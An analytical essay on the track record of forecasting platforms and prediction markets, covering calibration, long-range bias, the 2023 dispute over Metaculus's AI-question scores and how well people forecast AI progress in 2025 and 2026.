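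By 2025, brier.fyi, wasabipesto's successor to calibration.city, had linked 931 markets to equivalents on other platforms. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, but Metaculus did best on science, and Manifold ranked low. Many of the linked questions appeared on only some of the platforms, so the overall ranking still depends partly on which questions each platform asked.

### Forecasting contests and elections

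Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) describes a contest that gave 508 entrants the same questions. Prediction markets reached the 99.5th percentile on the 61 questions they covered. Most of these markets were tiny ones on Manifold, which had launched only months earlier. Entrants could spend no more than five minutes on each question, while traders had no time limit.

The markets did worse a year later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Manifold placed in the 89th percentile on 50 questions, behind the simple average of all entrants (95th) and Metaculus (99.5th). Manifold's markets averaged about 150 participants, but the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have scored higher, so a lack of participants can't fully explain the result. On a page about a possible rematch, Manifold attributed the loss partly to the site's small size at the start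 of 2023. Its users gave it an 18% chance of beating Metaculus in the 2024 contest. The markets' fall from the 99.5th to the 89th percentile also shows how much one year's questions can affect a ranking.

In *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, firstsigma scored forecasts made the day before the 2022 US midterms. Metaculus came first, followed by the polling site FiveThirtyEight. Good Judgment Open scored about the same as Metaculus's Community Prediction and better than any prediction market, and Manifold beat the real-money markets. But the results of the races were so closely related that firstsigma treats the whole election as roughly one data point.

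To estimate how much the result should change anyone's mind, firstsigma divided each site's probability that the Democrats would hold the Senate by the average across sites. The Metaculus Prediction was 54%, against an average of about 39%, so a reader who had trusted every site equally should now trust Metaculus 1.4 times as much. The factor for Manifold was 1.08. Similar results would have to occur roughly 10 to 50 times to reach conventional statistical significance. Manifold's good result also owed a lot to firstsigma, one of the site's largest traders, who had bet heavily on the Democrats and moved the price towards FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

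### Play money and real money

In 2025 an undergraduate announced on Manifold a plan to compare its accuracy with Polymarket's, using at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria. The student planned to take prices a week before resolution, add up the differences in log score, and randomly flip the signs of those differences 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would give Polymarket so large a lead. Early data showed that some neglected Manifold markets had stayed at wrong prices for weeks. One group of apparent errors arose because the student had mistakenly paired a market on the Federal Reserve's November 2024 decision with one on its November 2023 decision.

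Users could bet on whether the test would show Polymarket to be significantly more accurate. That market was still unresolved in September 2025, at 55%, and no result seems to have appeared since. Another comparison of the two sites, on the 2024 US election, has no final score either, although its organiser wrote on Manifold soon after the vote that Polymarket's forecasts looked better. Polymarket had given Trump higher odds in nearly every swing state, so this too is close to a single data point.

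*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money and a play-money site on American football games from the 2003–2004 season and found them equally accurate. The lead author worked for NewsFutures, which ran the play-money site.

In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) analysed 1,141 markets and reached a similar conclusion about Hypermind, a play-money market that has operated since 2014. Halfway through a market's life, Hypermind's prices differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119. After an adjustment for the mix of topics, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151.

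Hypermind published this assessment of itself, and the questions were not matched. Its Brier score may make it look more accurate than it is, because the analysis split each race with several candidates into separate yes/no questions. Most of these resolve No, and it is easy to score well on long shots. Servan-Schreiber accepts that the Brier comparison is only suggestive, but argues that calibration can be compared across different questions because it is an intrinsic property of a platform. That is doubtful, since 88% of the Kalshi markets fell into a single bin, 45–50%. Kalshi's calibration figure therefore mostly describes short-term bets that are close to coin flips.

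The report is still reasonable evidence that a play-money market can be about as well calibrated as the large real-money ones. It is weaker evidence about Manifold, because Hypermind's rules are different. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting balance and no refills, so poor forecasters lose their influence, whereas Manifold's users can buy more mana when they run out. Hypermind has also paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes.

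## What the records show about long-range and AI forecasts

Few public forecasts made more than a year or two ahead have resolved. The main early evidence comes from Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who in 2021 collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook and 798 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Dillon also checked Good Judgment Open and three other sites but found little usable long-range data there.

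PredictionBook was the richer source because it dated from 2008 and showed every individual forecast. Even there, only 3% of the forecasts came more than five years before the question resolved.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 10.4% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 10.4% |
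| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 8.2% |

Surprisingly, the Brier score improves as the forecasting range lengthens. The fourth column gives the average score that the same forecasts would earn if they were perfectly calibrated, which is lower when the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. This score falls by 0.020 from the top row to the bottom, while the actual score falls by 0.022. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore associated with users making more confident forecasts on long-range questions, probably because those questions were easier.

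*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an earlier analysis by niplav, found the same oddity. Across all PredictionBook forecasts, the correlation between Brier score and time to resolution was −0.02, so distant forecasts did very slightly better. On Metaculus it was +0.02, so they did very slightly worse. When niplav compared whole questions, questions that ran longer again had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, and Metaculus showed no clear pattern. But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both sites.

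These results are compatible if long-range questions are easier on average, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose forecasts on long-range questions average a Brier score of 0.12 five years before resolution and 0.06 six months before. Short-range questions open only six months before they resolve, and forecasts on them average 0.22. With equal numbers of each, forecasts made six months out average 0.14, which is worse than the five-year average of 0.12, even though forecasts on the long-range questions improved as resolution approached.

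The trend may not continue to longer horizons. niplav notes that slow-moving systems can be easy to predict over a few years and nearly random over decades. One attempt to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing produced estimates from one day to 18 years, depending on the site and the shape of the fitted curve. In the 2026 scrape, Manifold markets that took a year to resolve had essentially no skill soon after opening.

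### Overconfidence and the bias towards Yes

The overconfidence figures in the table measure how far forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. For forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, this works out as

$$\text{Overconfidence} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - 0.5)(o_i - 0.5)}{\sum_i (p_i - 0.5)^2}$$

Someone who always says 90% and is right 80% of the time is 25% overconfident, because 80% is a quarter of the way from 90% to 50%. A forecaster who is 100% overconfident would have done best to say 50% every time. A negative figure means underconfidence.

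Overconfidence was 47.8% among the 615 people who made a single PredictionBook forecast and 5.6% among the 76 who made more than 100. The one-time users' Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than always forecasting 50%. The evidence that practice explains the difference is weak. The users with more than 100 forecasts scored 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, and their overconfidence rose slightly. Their later questions may have been harder, since all users' scores on the same two sets of questions worsened by more, from 0.147 to 0.156. An explanation at least as likely as practice is that people who forecast badly soon stopped.

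This measure can also hide a Yes bias. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 30% chance and 15 of them happen. The forecasts were twice the actual rate, but the formula gives −75%, or severe underconfidence, because the actual rate was further from 50% than the forecasts.

Dillon found that events on both sites happened less often than users forecast, and that the gap widened the further away the events were. Based on a straight line fitted to the forecasts of PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts, events forecast at 70% happened 64% of the time when they were less than a year away, 53% at one to three years, 54% at three to five years and 49% beyond five years.

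These figures are rough. The line for the longest horizon turns a forecast of 10% into a negative probability, and Dillon treats it only as a guide to the direction of the error. On the calibration curve for forecasts over five years, each bin between 30% and 90% contains only 25 to 43 forecasts, so two standard deviations of sampling error is 13 to 19 percentage points even if the forecasts are independent.

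Metaculus's Community Prediction was very well calibrated within a year of resolution but showed the same bias at longer horizons. Its Brier score was 0.151 under a year, 0.167 at one to two years and 0.169 beyond two years. (The published table labels the last two rows "2-4" and "5-10", apparently by mistake; the horizons here come from the study's text.) In the group beyond two years, only two questions reached 90%, both briefly.

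Dillon tentatively suggests that people neglect base rates and hesitate to give a very low probability to a plausible event that has years left to happen. Forecasts of 50% were, if anything, rarer at long range. This counts against another possible explanation, that people fall back on 50% when they know little, even though well under half of questions resolve Yes.

### How early resolution distorts the record

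The way Dillon grouped the forecasts may explain some of the bias. Suppose forecasters open 100 independent questions in 2026 about whether various events will happen by 2046. They correctly give each event a 40% chance, and 40 of the events happen, spread evenly over the 20 years.

By 2036, 20 of the questions have resolved, all of them Yes, because no question can resolve No before the deadline. A calibration curve for these 20 has a single point, with a forecast of 40% and an observed frequency of 100%. The forecasters appear severely underconfident, and their Brier score is 0.36 instead of the 0.24 they will have once every question has resolved. Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zero, which protects users' incentives, but the calibration data still lack the questions that will resolve No.

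Waiting until 2046 and plotting all 100 questions gives the right curve. Sorting those forecasts by how long each question took to resolve, as Dillon did, introduces the opposite error. The final year contains 2 Yes answers and all 60 No answers, so among opening forecasts made more than 19 years before resolution, events given a 40% chance happen only 3% of the time. Perfectly calibrated forecasters therefore appear to have a large Yes bias at long range.

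The effect is weaker on real questions because their deadlines vary, but it runs in the same direction as Dillon's result, and the study doesn't separate it from genuine bias. A sound test would sort forecasts by the time left until the original deadline and leave out every question whose deadline had not passed, even if it had already resolved. Twenty-year questions could therefore be included only twenty years after they opened.

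### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In the EA Forum analysis of March 2023, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 overall and 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category. The analyst called the AI score close to random, since always saying 50% scores 0.25. About 36.5% of the yes/no questions in the category had resolved Yes, and forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.232. The Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168.

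In a reply published on 30 May 2023, Metaculus objected that the category contained only a small part of the site's AI questions. It combined four categories to get 64 resolved yes/no questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

In its reply, Metaculus also simulated what a good score would look like on these questions. It treated the average Community Prediction on each question as the true probability, drew random outcomes many times, and scored the same forecasts against them. Even though this made the forecasts perfectly calibrated by construction, they scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that it had too little data to reject perfect calibration and that nobody could fairly call the record "near chance".

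The first conclusion is right, but it doesn't establish the second, because always forecasting the base rate also gives perfect calibration. The analyst's complaint was about discrimination, which can be tested by comparing the score with that of a base-rate forecast. Metaculus compared it with 0.25 instead. If 36.5% of the 64 questions also resolved Yes, the Brier skill score was about 0.11 for the Community Prediction and 0.22 for the Metaculus Prediction. Both did better than the base rate, but well below what the site achieved on other topics.

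Metaculus had stronger evidence from questions whose answer is a number or a date. Users forecast these with a whole probability distribution, and the reply scored them with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. The question's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the answer will be at most $x$, and the answer turns out to be $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

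where the second term is 1 if $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the average Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "Will the answer be at most $x$?", so lower is better. For someone certain of a single value, it equals the distance between that value and the answer. If they are certain that an AI system will score 60 out of 100 on a test and it scores 70, their CRPS is 0.10. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the range gets 0.083 if the answer is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end.

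On 88 AI questions of this kind, the Community Prediction averaged 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, while an even spread would have averaged 0.172. Metaculus resampled the questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the advantage. It acknowledged that luck could more easily explain the yes/no result. An even spread is a weak baseline, however, because it is easy to beat when a question's range is unnecessarily wide. A comparison with simple extrapolation of past trends would have been more informative.

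The Metaculus Prediction lost its usual advantage on these questions. In a discussion under the reply, a Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst-predicted ones, and that pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes increased the error.

The analyst found that the simple median did not improve on the base rate across a few dozen questions. Metaculus found that results looked better on a broader set of questions and that forecasts of quantities were informative. Both findings are based on questions that had resolved by spring 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

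### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a later scoring of Metaculus's AI questions alone. Forecasts collected elsewhere give some idea of how well people predicted the same events.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people who forecast where AI would stand about a year later. Most of them came through a newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, were mostly close:

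| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

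The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The median probabilities for three of them were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three resolved Yes. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50% would score, though three closely related questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. The fourth question never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

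Forecasts that ran into 2026 had larger errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions by several groups with outcomes as of October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

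Todd chose which forecasts to examine and found that a few were accurate, including the common expectation that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. However, most of the errors about capabilities were in the same direction. None of these forecasts came from Metaculus, but its users faced the same uncertainty about how quickly AI would improve.

### Why long-range AI forecasts remain largely untested

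Shared uncertainty greatly reduces how much a set of AI questions can reveal. Metaculus noted in its reply that a mistake about something fundamental, such as access to hardware, can spoil forecasts on many other AI questions. If the errors on $n$ questions all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

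independent questions. For the 64 questions in the reply, a correlation of just 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about nine. The simulation assumed a correlation of zero, so it understated how much the score could vary by luck.

There are also very few old forecasts to score. The EA Forum analyst found only eight Metaculus questions, on any topic, that had a forecast from five years before they resolved. The analyst's wider sample had 199 AI questions, of which 50 had resolved, and the average time from publication to actual or scheduled resolution was 30 years. There are presumably more than eight five-year forecasts to score now than in March 2023, because questions from 2020 and 2021 are old enough to count. But the AI questions that resolve first are those with short deadlines and those settled by early events, so they are a poor sample of the rest.

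The best-known forecasts on Metaculus are still unresolved. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) can stay open until 2200. Its median date was October 2027 in late October 2025 and September 2027 around mid-2026, when the question was still unresolved. A companion question with stricter criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus), was still open in November 2026. Its median had moved from June 2033 to April 2030 in little more than a year. A large revision may be a sensible response to new evidence or a correction of an earlier mistake, and nobody can score either median until the question resolves.

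Even then, the score may not measure what readers want to know. The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a text conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person, a mathematics exam for American school leavers, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system's training data must contain fewer than ten copies of the exam, which outsiders can hardly check because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. Critics have also pointed out that a judge could identify a chatbot by asking for something it has been trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon.

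The question could therefore stay open long after AI systems can do most office work. It could also resolve while they still struggle with long projects, since all the tests are short. Some users may be ignoring the written criteria and forecasting when their own idea of general AI will arrive. Their forecasts could then be right about the technology and still score badly.
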